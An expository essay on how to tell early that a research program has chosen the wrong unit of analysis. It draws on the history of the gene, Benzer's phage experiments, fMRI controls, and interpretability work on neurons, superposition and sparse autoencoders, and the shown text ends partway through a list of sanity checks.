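# How to tell early that a research program is studying the wrong unit of analysis

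## What a unit of analysis is and how it can be wrong

A unit of analysis is the kind of part that researchers describe, count, compare and use in explanations. Any science that breaks a system into parts needs one. Researchers usually choose it early, before they have much evidence about where the system's real divisions lie. They then build instruments to measure it, fill databases with it and train students to think in terms of it. Some fields have worked for years with a unit that turned out to be a poor choice.

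In genetics the usual unit is the gene, roughly a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. Geneticists can describe a gene by its sequence of chemical letters, count genes (humans have about 20,000 that code for proteins) and compare a human gene with its counterpart in a mouse. They can also use genes to explain conditions such as sickle-cell disease, which comes from a one-letter change in the gene for part of the hemoglobin molecule.

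Neuroscience has long used the neuron, or nerve cell, as a unit of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "neuron doctrine", the view that individual neurons are the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. A physiologist working in this tradition lowers an electrode next to one cell in the visual cortex, finds that it fires most when the animal sees a bar at a certain tilt, and describes the cell as a detector of that tilt.

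Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, pose the same problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, have proposed several units. One is the artificial neuron, which outputs a single number. Another is the feature, a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, made the speculative claim that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks". Neurons are known to exist because engineers build them into the network, but a feature is a hypothesis about the network, and research has to establish whether it exists.

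### Five kinds of wrong unit

A unit is too coarse when it lumps together parts that behave differently. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) uses the example of total cholesterol, which adds together LDL and HDL, two kinds of blood particle with different links to heart disease. Suppose two diets each raise the total by ten points, one through LDL and the other through HDL. A ten-point rise then has no single effect on the heart for researchers to find, however many patients they enroll. Sharkey and colleagues see a similar problem in networks, where experiments that edit whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit.

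The opposite error is to draw distinctions that make no difference. *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on statistical physics, describes variables that are too fine because some of their distinct values have exactly the same consequences for what happens next. For example, cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the triplets GAA and GAG both specify the amino acid glutamic acid. Someone who explains a protein's sequence in terms of triplets has two entries for glutamic acid when one would be enough, and splits the evidence about it between them.

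Units can also cut across the real divisions, so that each one contains pieces of several parts but no complete part. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a small artificial case with two separate mechanisms, in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. A researcher who does not know this studies the average of X₁ and X₂ and the average of Y₁ and Y₂, and asks which average influences the other. Suppose Y₁ copies any change in X₁, and X₂ copies any change in Y₂. Raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, so the X average looks like the cause. Raising X₂ by 2 also raises the X average by 1, but the Y average does not change. Raising Y₂ by 2 raises both averages by 1 again, and now the Y average looks like the cause. Two laboratories that moved the averages in different ways would publish opposite findings, though neither had made an experimental mistake. Total cholesterol can be fixed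 as a unit by splitting it into its two components, but here the researcher has to regroup the quantities, putting X₁ with Y₁ and X₂ with Y₂.

Some units of analysis don't correspond to anything real. In the early nineteenth century the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided the brain into 27 "organs", each responsible for a faculty such as pride or the love of offspring, and his followers claimed to read the size of each organ from the bumps on the skull. They could describe and count these organs and compare them between people, so they never ran short of data. But a procedure that always produces a list of parts can't show that the parts exist.

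Finally, a unit may be sound but suit a different purpose, so anyone who calls a unit wrong should say what it is wrong for. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) states that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", but argues that there are rational grounds for defending some choices and criticizing others. For example, the DNA triplets GAA and GAG are interchangeable for someone who wants to know a protein's sequence. But cells can translate them at different speeds, so a biotechnologist who wants bacteria to make more of the protein has good reason to distinguish them.

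### Three problems with the same symptoms

When a research program studies a bad unit, results fail to replicate and behavior stays unexplained. The same symptoms appear when researchers test a false hypothesis about a good unit or measure a good unit badly.

Suppose a neuroscientist reports that a certain cell in a monkey's cortex fires when the animal is about to reach left, but a week later it doesn't. Perhaps the cell signals where the monkey is looking, and monkeys tend to look where they reach. Then the claim was false, but the cell is still a sensible thing to study, and an experiment that tracks the eyes separately will show what it does. Perhaps the electrode drifted and picked up a neighboring cell. Then the claim may well be true, and recording with a steadier electrode can confirm it. Or perhaps no single cell reliably encodes the direction of the reach, but the joint activity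 of many cells does, which neuroscientists call a population code. Then new hypotheses about single cells will keep failing, even with better electrodes, while predictions based on many cells together will succeed.

Each of the three problems needs a different fix: a new hypothesis, a better measurement or a new unit. A researcher can rarely tell from one failed experiment which fix to try. Repeated failures across many hypotheses and several instruments suggest that the unit is wrong, although the hypotheses may all have been poor.

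### Layers, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers use as input.

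Most of the neurons that interpretability researchers study are in the MLPs. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −3, and a constant of 2, the sum is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs 1. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The neuron's output is called its activation, a word that can also mean the list of outputs for a whole layer.

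A direction is a weighted combination of activations, treated as one quantity. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

In some parts of a model, there is a reason to treat single-neuron directions differently from other directions. The nonlinear function inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so an engineer could mix its coordinates and undo the mixing in the neighboring weights without changing the model's behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, which it calls a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what one neuron means,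 though there may be no clear answer.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behavior for more than one of the concepts.

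One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can do this. They trained a network to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When it had to compress five features into two numbers, the network kept only the two most important if the features were nearly always present. If the features were rare, it kept more of them by giving them overlapping directions.

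The overlap causes errors, which they call interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbors. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features with a common neighbor appear together, that neighbor still reads 0.31 after the subtraction even though it is absent, and the two real features lower each other's readings so much that both end up at zero. This arrangement works well only if such coincidences are rare, which is why the hypothesis assumes that features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

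Superposition is a theory about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when the features do not outnumber them. For example, two features might lie along perpendicular directions in a layer of two neurons, with neither direction lined up with a neuron. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Under either explanation, individual neurons do not match individual features, provided that the features are real and the things a neuron responds to can fairly be called unrelated.

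### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without already knowing the features. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Many papers call the entries in this list "features". Sharkey and colleagues note the alternative term "latents", which is safer because an entry may not correspond to a feature of the model.

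An SAE has two steps and a training objective:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \qquad \text{(reconstruction loss plus sparsity penalty)}$$

Here h is the list of activations from the original model, and z lists how active each latent is. The encoder computes z from h using the weights W_enc and the constants b_enc. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of z. Many versions also subtract a constant from h at the start. The first term of the objective L is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the entries of z, multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses to set how heavily to penalize activity.

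In a small example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes h₁ − h₂ for latent 1, h₂ − 2h₁ for latent 2 and h₁ + 2h₂ − 6 for latent 3, then applies ReLU to each. For the activations h = (3, 4), these sums are −1, −2 and 5, so z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from a single latent. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Latents 1 and 2 could have reconstructed the same activations with z = (3, 4, 0), but the penalty would have been 0.7. This difference pushes training toward descriptions that use few latents. For h = (3, 5), the encoder gives z = (0, 0, 7) and the decoder returns (4.2, 5.6). The squared errors add up to 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8, and the total loss is 2.5. The difference between the activations and their reconstruction is called the residual.

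The penalty uses the sizes of the entries because a small change in an active latent does not change the number of active latents, so penalizing that number would give training almost no signal. But as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE can reduce a penalty on sizes without becoming sparser. It could halve the 5 to 2.5 and double the direction to (1.2, 1.6), which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction the same. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. A later variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each input.

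Real SAEs are much larger. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained them on a one-layer language model, and Anthropic's announcement of the work reports that 512 neurons became more than 4,000 features. A transcoder is similar, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output, also using a few latents at a time.

The equations reward accurate and sparse reconstruction but contain no term for whether a latent means anything to the model. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that a trained SAE gives a sparse description of the activations, and that claiming its latents are the model's unique set of concepts requires more evidence. It also warns that papers use words such as "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, so two groups can appear to disagree about a unit when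 they have measured different things.

### Circuits and ablation

A list of a model's parts doesn't explain how the model does anything, so researchers also look for circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a behavior. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE latents, and its edges are the causal influences between them. A neuron that matters at two positions in a sentence counts as two nodes. A researcher who traces a circuit has therefore already chosen a smaller unit, and any fault in that choice carries over to the circuit. The circuit can also have faults of its own, for instance if it includes half of one mechanism and half of another.

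Researchers usually test a unit or a circuit by ablation, which means switching a unit off, or fixing it at its average value, to see what changes. If a neuron has activation 3 on the current input and averages 2 over a large body of text, zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 2. Zero ablation is simpler, but it can push the model into states that never arise in normal use. Mean ablation depends on which text the researcher averages over. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behavior remains, which they call faithfulness.

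*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that favor words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. With the six neurons set to zero, its top prediction is "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". On prompts where the group as a whole mattered, removing any one of the six changed almost nothing, because the others made up for the loss. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them had much to do with the grammar.

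Interpretability researchers took up these units in a rough order, starting with single neurons. As reports of polysemantic neurons accumulated, researchers turned to features, and from 2023 SAEs became the main way to look for them. Researchers then began to connect latents into circuits. *Zoom In* had already described circuits of features in 2020, but often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, including Arora and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, whose *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reported that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons.

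## Stating what the unit must do before testing it

The first check on a unit of analysis, which requires no data, is to write down what the unit is supposed to be, specifically enough that an experiment could prove the description wrong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that neural network researchers tend to skip this step. They start with neurons, features or circuits, get promising results, and assume that the network organizes the behavior at that level. Hu and colleagues would have them treat the choice as a hypothesis, but a hypothesis such as "the neuron is the unit of this network" can't be tested until someone says what a unit has to do.

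### Two sets of criteria

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are stronger than interactions between them, but the interactions between them still matter. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) gives his two conditions. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, it depends only on the total or average effect of the others, not on their internal details.

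Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven, the cubicles within a room become about equally warm in a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out. An engineer can predict the slow part from each room's average temperature. Suppose someone who can't see the walls treats the east half of one room and the west half of the next as one unit. Warming a single cubicle would expose the mistake, because the heat would reach some cubicles outside the unit before others inside it.

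Researchers gain a great deal when a system divides in this way. *The Architecture of Complexity* also describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, or $100^{10}$ combinations. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, a thief can work on one dial at a time and needs about 500 trials on average.

*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) describes Simon's picture as a hierarchy in which interactions grow stronger by orders of magnitude at each step down, for instance from molecules to atoms to elementary particles. Near-decomposability can therefore show that someone has drawn the boundaries badly at one level, but it can't determine which level to study. It also comes in degrees, so a researcher should decide in advance how much stronger the internal interactions have to be.

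By Simon's standard, the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word after "an" are poor units individually, because the importance of each depends heavily on the other five. The group is a better candidate.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set a stricter standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no variants that would serve equally well, a complete set leaves out no feature that an explanation needs, and the members of an atomic set don't break down into smaller units. In one of their examples, a network represents three colors and three shapes. A set of six units (red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle) is complete, and so is a set of nine units such as "blue square", one for each combination. The set of nine is not atomic, because "blue square"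 breaks down into "blue" and "square".

An experiment could count against each of these properties, and Leask and colleagues concluded from their experiments that SAE latents are not canonical. Their standard conflicts with Simon's in allowing only one list of parts, whereas he allowed for good parts at several levels of the same system.

### The classical gene

In the early twentieth century, geneticists defined the gene by what happened to it in experiments, and these definitions eventually exposed a fault in the unit. In the classical view, the gene was at once the smallest unit of inheritance, recombination, mutation and function (Portin, 2002, *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*). Thomas Hunt Morgan and his group, who bred fruit flies, pictured the genes on a chromosome as beads on a string.

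When a female fly makes eggs, the two chromosomes in a pair can swap stretches, a process called recombination. If genes are like beads on a string, these swaps happen only between genes, never inside one. A fly that carries two different mutations of the same gene, one on each chromosome, should then never produce an egg with a normal copy of that gene.

On this view, a mutation changes a whole bead. Hermann Muller found in the 1920s that the number of mutations in flies rose in proportion to the dose of X-rays. Geneticists knew that radiation came in indivisible packets and inferred that the hereditary material did too.

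To test for function, a geneticist takes two mutations with the same visible effect and breeds a fly that inherits one from its mother and the other from its father. Both mutations must be recessive, meaning one normal copy of the gene hides them. If the fly looks normal, each parent has supplied what the other's chromosome lacks, so the mutations lie in different genes. If it looks abnormal, they lie in the same gene.

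The classical view may have been less unified than this. According to Kitcher's *Genes* (1982), most geneticists, including Muller, thought a mutation altered only part of a gene. So the discovery that mutations were smaller than genes would not have surprised them much. The more serious trouble came from a clash between function and recombination.

Morgan's group had an early chance to notice this. In 1913 one of its members, Alfred Sturtevant, concluded that the mutations for white and eosin (pinkish) eyes were versions of one gene, because he saw no recombination between them. Kitcher notes that a large enough sample of flies would probably have revealed some.

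Clear exceptions appeared in the 1940s. Portin credits Oliver (1940) and Lewis (1941) with discovering that some fly mutations recombined, at very low rates, even though the function test placed them in the same gene. In 1949 Green and Green arranged mutations within the fly's *lozenge* gene in a line. Researchers usually called such mutations "pseudo-alleles" (alleles are alternative versions of one gene), according to *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955). The name made them sound like a special case. As Kitcher describes the dispute, geneticists could either keep their existing genes and accept recombination inside them, or insist that recombination never happens inside a gene and redraw the boundaries. Both options had supporters into the early 1950s.

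### Benzer's experiments on phage T4

Recombination inside a gene is so rare that fly breeders could hardly study it. Seymour Benzer solved this problem by studying rII, a small region of DNA in T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Standard T4 grows in both the B and K strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Phages with an rII mutation can't grow in K but still grow in B, where they leave unusually large clear spots, or plaques, on a layer of bacteria.

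Benzer (1959), in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, describes infecting B cells with two different rII mutants at once so that their DNA could recombine. If one mutant has a defect on the left of the region and the other has one on the right, an exchange between the two points can produce a phage with neither defect. Benzer then spread the offspring on the second host, K, where only phages without a defect could grow, so a plaque revealed a recombinant even if it was one among millions of mutants. He found the total number of phages by counting the plaques that the same offspring formed on B.

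Some mutants return to the standard form by a new mutation, and their plaques on K look like those of recombinants. For the 1959 study, Benzer therefore used only mutants that showed no sign of reverting, 145 of the roughly 2,000 he began with.

Benzer used the smallest recombination frequencies to estimate how finely DNA could be divided. Qiao (2025), in *Benzer Phage System*, goes through the arithmetic of the 1955 estimate. Benzer put the length of the whole T4 map at 200 units, where one unit means recombination in 1% of offspring, and the length of its DNA at about 200,000 nucleotide pairs (the letters of the genetic text). One pair then corresponds to 200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.001 units, or 0.001% recombination. The lowest frequency above zero that he observed was about 0.013%, or roughly 13 pairs. Later work increased the map length to 1,500 units, or 0.0075% per pair, so the true distance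 was less than two pairs.

Benzer could have detected recombination in one phage out of 100 million, a frequency about 10,000 times lower than the lowest he found. The limit therefore came from the DNA, not his method. If the two frequencies had been close, he could not have told whether he had reached an indivisible unit or only the limit of what his method could detect.

To find the units of function, Benzer used the cis-trans test, a version of the function test for flies. He infected K cells with two mutants together, so that each phage carried one defect (the trans arrangement). If the defects affect different functions, each phage supplies what the other lacks and both multiply. If they affect the same function, neither can grow. As a control, he put both defects in one phage and paired it with a standard phage (the cis arrangement). The phages always grew in this arrangement, which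 showed that two defects in the same cell did not by themselves stop growth.

The trans results divided the mutants into two groups, A and B. Any mutant in A could make up for any mutant in B, but two mutants from the same group could not make up for each other. A few mutants failed with both groups. On the map Benzer had made from recombination, all the A defects lay to the left of a single dividing line and all the B defects to the right. The mutants that failed with both groups had defects that extended across the line.

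The classical gene was supposed to be the unit of function, recombination and mutation. Benzer called each of the two functional units a cistron. A recon was the smallest element that recombination could separate from its neighbors, and a muton was the smallest element whose alteration could produce a mutant.

| Unit | Experiment that defines it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cistron | Two defects in it cannot make up for each other in the trans arrangement | Hundreds of nucleotide pairs, on Benzer's 1959 estimate |
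| Recon | Recombination can separate it from its neighbors but cannot divide it | One nucleotide pair |
| Muton | Changing it is enough to produce a mutant, and no smaller change is | One nucleotide pair |

The sizes of the recon and the muton in the table come from Charles Yanofsky's group. Portin reports that the group matched both to a single nucleotide pair by studying a bacterial protein. Benzer went on to map about 20,000 mutants and deletions, according to the obituary *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007 The Man Who Took Us from Genes to Behaviour*. Geneticists could now represent rII as a line of about 1,000 recombination units.

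That line was itself a claim that could have failed. Some of Benzer's mutants had lost a whole stretch of DNA, and two such mutants could not produce standard offspring if their missing stretches overlapped. In a flat sheet, four defects can overlap in a ring, so that each touches its two neighbors but not the one opposite. No four stretches of a line can do this, and a single such ring among the results would have refuted the linear structure. Benzer crossed 19 mutants in all 171 pairs and found that every result fitted a line. He calculated how often random results would do so:

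$$P \le \frac{(n!)^2}{2^{n(n-1)/2}} \approx 10^{-17} \quad \text{for } n = 19$$

The denominator is the number of possible patterns of yes and no across the pairs. One factor of n! is the number of patterns that fit a line when the mutants are in a given order, and the other is the number of possible orders. Benzer cautioned that this ruled out random data but not every alternative to a line, such as a structure with a branch that his mutants happened not to reveal.

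### Definitions that should agree

The early warning sign of a bad unit in this episode was that several experimental definitions were supposed to pick out the same thing but did not, as two pairs of Benzer's mutants show. Mutants r164 and r168 recombined readily in B but could not grow together in K, so they had defects in separable parts of one functional unit. Mutants r164 and r638 grew well together in K even though their defects were so close that they rarely recombined. This second result also ruled out the possibility that mutants grew in K only because recombination had turned some of them into standard phages.

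Agreement between two definitions of a unit means little when the experiments are coarse. With Sturtevant's sample of flies, tests of function and recombination gave the same result for white and eosin eyes, so the classical gene passed a test that it would probably have failed with more flies. A researcher who reports that two definitions agree should also say how large a disagreement the experiment could have detected.

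A disagreement also doesn't mean that the old unit was useless. The cistron kept much of what geneticists had meant by "gene", and Portin treats the two words as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gene* reports that Benzer came to consider "gene" a "dirty word" because it hid the differences between the three units.

The word "feature" can cause the same problem. Some researchers find a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as "this text is in French" from a model's activations. Others look for a direction that changes the model's behavior when they adjust it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can be highly accurate even when adjusting the same direction has no reliable effect. Hu and colleagues also distinguish between information a researcher can extract and information the network uses. If the direction that reveals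 French text is not the one that makes the model write French, "the French feature" may be a name for two things. Alternatively, the adjustment may have been too crude, which would be a measurement problem. Researchers can better tell which explanation is right if they state beforehand which methods should agree and how closely.

### One true unit or many useful ones

Richard Goldschmidt argued that there was no correct way to divide chromosomes into functional units, and defenders of the classical gene often replied that one particular division was the natural one. Kitcher thinks both sides were wrong. He holds that there are "various natural ways to segment the chromosomes", and that the choice among them depends on what a biologist wants to explain. A three-letter codon is a functional unit, and so is a long region that codes for several proteins and shapes one visible trait.

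Even the cis-trans test gives different answers for different purposes. Kitcher argues this using "leaky" mutants, whose damaged protein still partly works. Suppose two mutations lie in the DNA for one protein, and an organism has one of them on each copy of the chromosome. It makes only damaged protein, but that protein works well enough to keep the organism looking healthy. A geneticist who judges by appearance sees no difference between cis and trans and assigns the mutations to two cistrons, while a biochemist who examines the protein sees a difference and assigns them to one. Benzer left seriously leaky mutants out of his 1959 study, which may partly explain why his groups were so clean.

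The cistron's later history also supports Kitcher. By the 1960s geneticists expected each cistron to specify one protein chain, but from the 1970s they found genes in separate pieces, genes that overlapped, and single stretches of DNA with several products, including one in the sea slug *Aplysia* that gives rise to eleven protein products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some biologists have given up on defining the gene precisely and use the word as the context requires. Kitcher observes that researchers often avoid the issue by asking questions about the genetic material, such as how DNA copies itself, that they can answer without dividing the DNA into genes.

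But the recon and the muton are evidence for the other side. The recon is defined by exchange and the muton by damage. Nothing in these definitions guarantees that they pick out the same thing, yet both led to the single nucleotide pair. That would be a strange coincidence if the nucleotide pair were only a convenient way to describe DNA. Genetics seems to have a privileged smallest part but no privileged unit of function, so the answer to the dispute may differ between levels of the same system.

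Interpretability researchers are having a similar argument. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough SAE might find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers either to look for them with other methods or to choose the SAE size that suits the task. Joshi and colleagues prefer to ask what the available experiments can determine. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two proposed lists of features may be indistinguishable under every experiment run so far. The evidence then supports a class of lists, and a researcher should say so without claiming to know which one is real.

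Someone who claims to have found the true units has more to prove. If the latent for French text is a true unit of the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should also contain it, and a larger SAE should contain it without splitting it. Other methods suited to detecting the feature should find it too. Once the researcher has ruled out faulty measurement, failing any of these tests counts against the claim.

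Someone who claims only that the latent is useful can accept all of those failures, but has to name the use before seeing the results. They might claim that the latent detects French in customers' messages more accurately than the best single neuron, on messages not used to choose either. Joshi and colleagues would also state where the success should carry over, for example to Canadian French or to messages with spelling mistakes. If researchers choose the use afterwards, they can find one for almost any unit, and the claim that a unit is useful becomes as hard to refute as Gall's map of the brain.

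## Testing the method where the right answer is known

A precise claim about a unit is worth little if the method for finding the unit would seem to succeed on anything. Researchers can check this by trying the method on controls, which are cases where they already know the right answer. A sound method finds nothing in a negative control, because there is nothing to find. In a positive control, researchers know the true parts, often because an engineer built them, and can check that the method recovers them. A method needs to pass both kinds of control, since a pregnancy test that turns positive even in tap water would pass every positive control but fail the negative one.

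### A brain scan of a dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used a dead salmon as a negative control. They put it in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner recorded a signal related to blood oxygen in 8,064 small blocks of space, called voxels. They compared each voxel's signal during photographs and rest, and counted the voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Sixteen voxels met this threshold, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

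At that threshold, 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives by chance. Neighboring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to clump together, and ignoring isolated voxels does little to remove them. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the probability of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. No voxels remained active under either correction, even when the limit was relaxed from 5% to 25%.

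In a longer paper on the same scan, Bennett and colleagues surveyed five journals and found that 347 of 490 brain-imaging studies from 2008 (71%) had made such a correction. The other 29% had used a procedure that could produce apparent signs of social reasoning in a dead salmon. Their findings could still be true, since a real effect also passes a loose test. The salmon result showed a fault in the measurement and was not evidence against voxels or brain regions as units of analysis, since a better threshold fixed the fault without changing the units. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

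### Networks that have learned nothing

The closest equivalent of a dead salmon for an artificial network is a copy with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an analysis of a randomized version of the language model BERT on 300 sentences from movie reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was favorable, and a probe classified reviews as favorable or unfavorable better than chance.

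A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. A greater concern in the paper is results that are far above chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. No correction removes these, so the researcher has to analyze a random network too and compare the results.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a latent, they had a language model read text that activated it and write a description. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. Researchers call this automated interpretability,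 and many had treated a high score as a sign that an SAE had found real features.

In the largest model, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained original. Trained models had a clearer lead at small sizes. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also ran a more severe control. They kept the trained weights but replaced the input for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell to about chance, so the score can detect a complete absence of structure. But a random transformer has plenty of structure. It turns each word into its own consistent list of numbers, so a latent that responds only to "bank" can exist in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve the sparse structure of language, or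 even amplify it, and their toy experiments gave some support to both ideas.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if later latents represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. The noise control also had high entropy, because a latent that responds to noise responds to everything. Entropy is therefore informative only alongside a score for whether the latent makes sense.

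The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess models, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. This may be because a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, whereas a word is already present in the input.

### Neurons and random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomize the units. If neurons are a network's natural parts, they should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. The interpretability company Goodfire has also used random directions as a baseline.

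Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried this on networks that recognized handwritten digits and photographs. For each neuron, they looked at the test images that activated it most. For example, one neuron's images were digits with a round stroke at the bottom. They did the same for random directions, found that those images also shared obvious features, and concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for interpreting the network.

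Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They studied 256 neurons in a late layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognize places. Each neuron produces a coarse map of its activity across the image. They marked the regions where the neuron was in the top 0.5% of its activity and compared them with regions people had labeled with concepts such as "lamp". The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either region. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the lamp covers 80 and they share 30, the score is 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

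They then applied a random rotation, which replaced the 256 neurons with 256 perpendicular mixtures of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations did less damage. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it and classify images exactly as before. The neurons in this layer therefore matched concepts better than the random mixtures did, a difference that measuring the network's accuracy could not reveal. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up, also concluded that neurons were significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes.

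Both findings could be correct, because the tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged each direction by eye, from the few images that activated it most strongly. Images that strongly activate the same mixture of neurons probably resemble each other, and people are good at seeing what a few similar pictures share. If a direction mixes a lamp neuron with a bed neuron, for example, its top images may all show bedrooms with lamps, which looks coherent. But the direction wouldn't pick out either lamps or beds accurately, so it could fail the stricter test used by Bau and colleagues. That test also counted different concepts, so 256 readable directions would score badly if they all represented the same few. The two groups used different networks as well.

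The 2017 test is better evidence, since it had a numerical result that could have gone either way. But it is biased, because it gives no credit to a direction that tracks something real that is missing from the list of labels. Comparing neurons with random directions is also a weak test, because some other, carefully chosen set of directions might do better than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

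Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAE latents. They built three handicapped SAEs, each with a part fixed at random values or held close to them:

- In the Frozen Decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. Training can only adjust when the latents become active.
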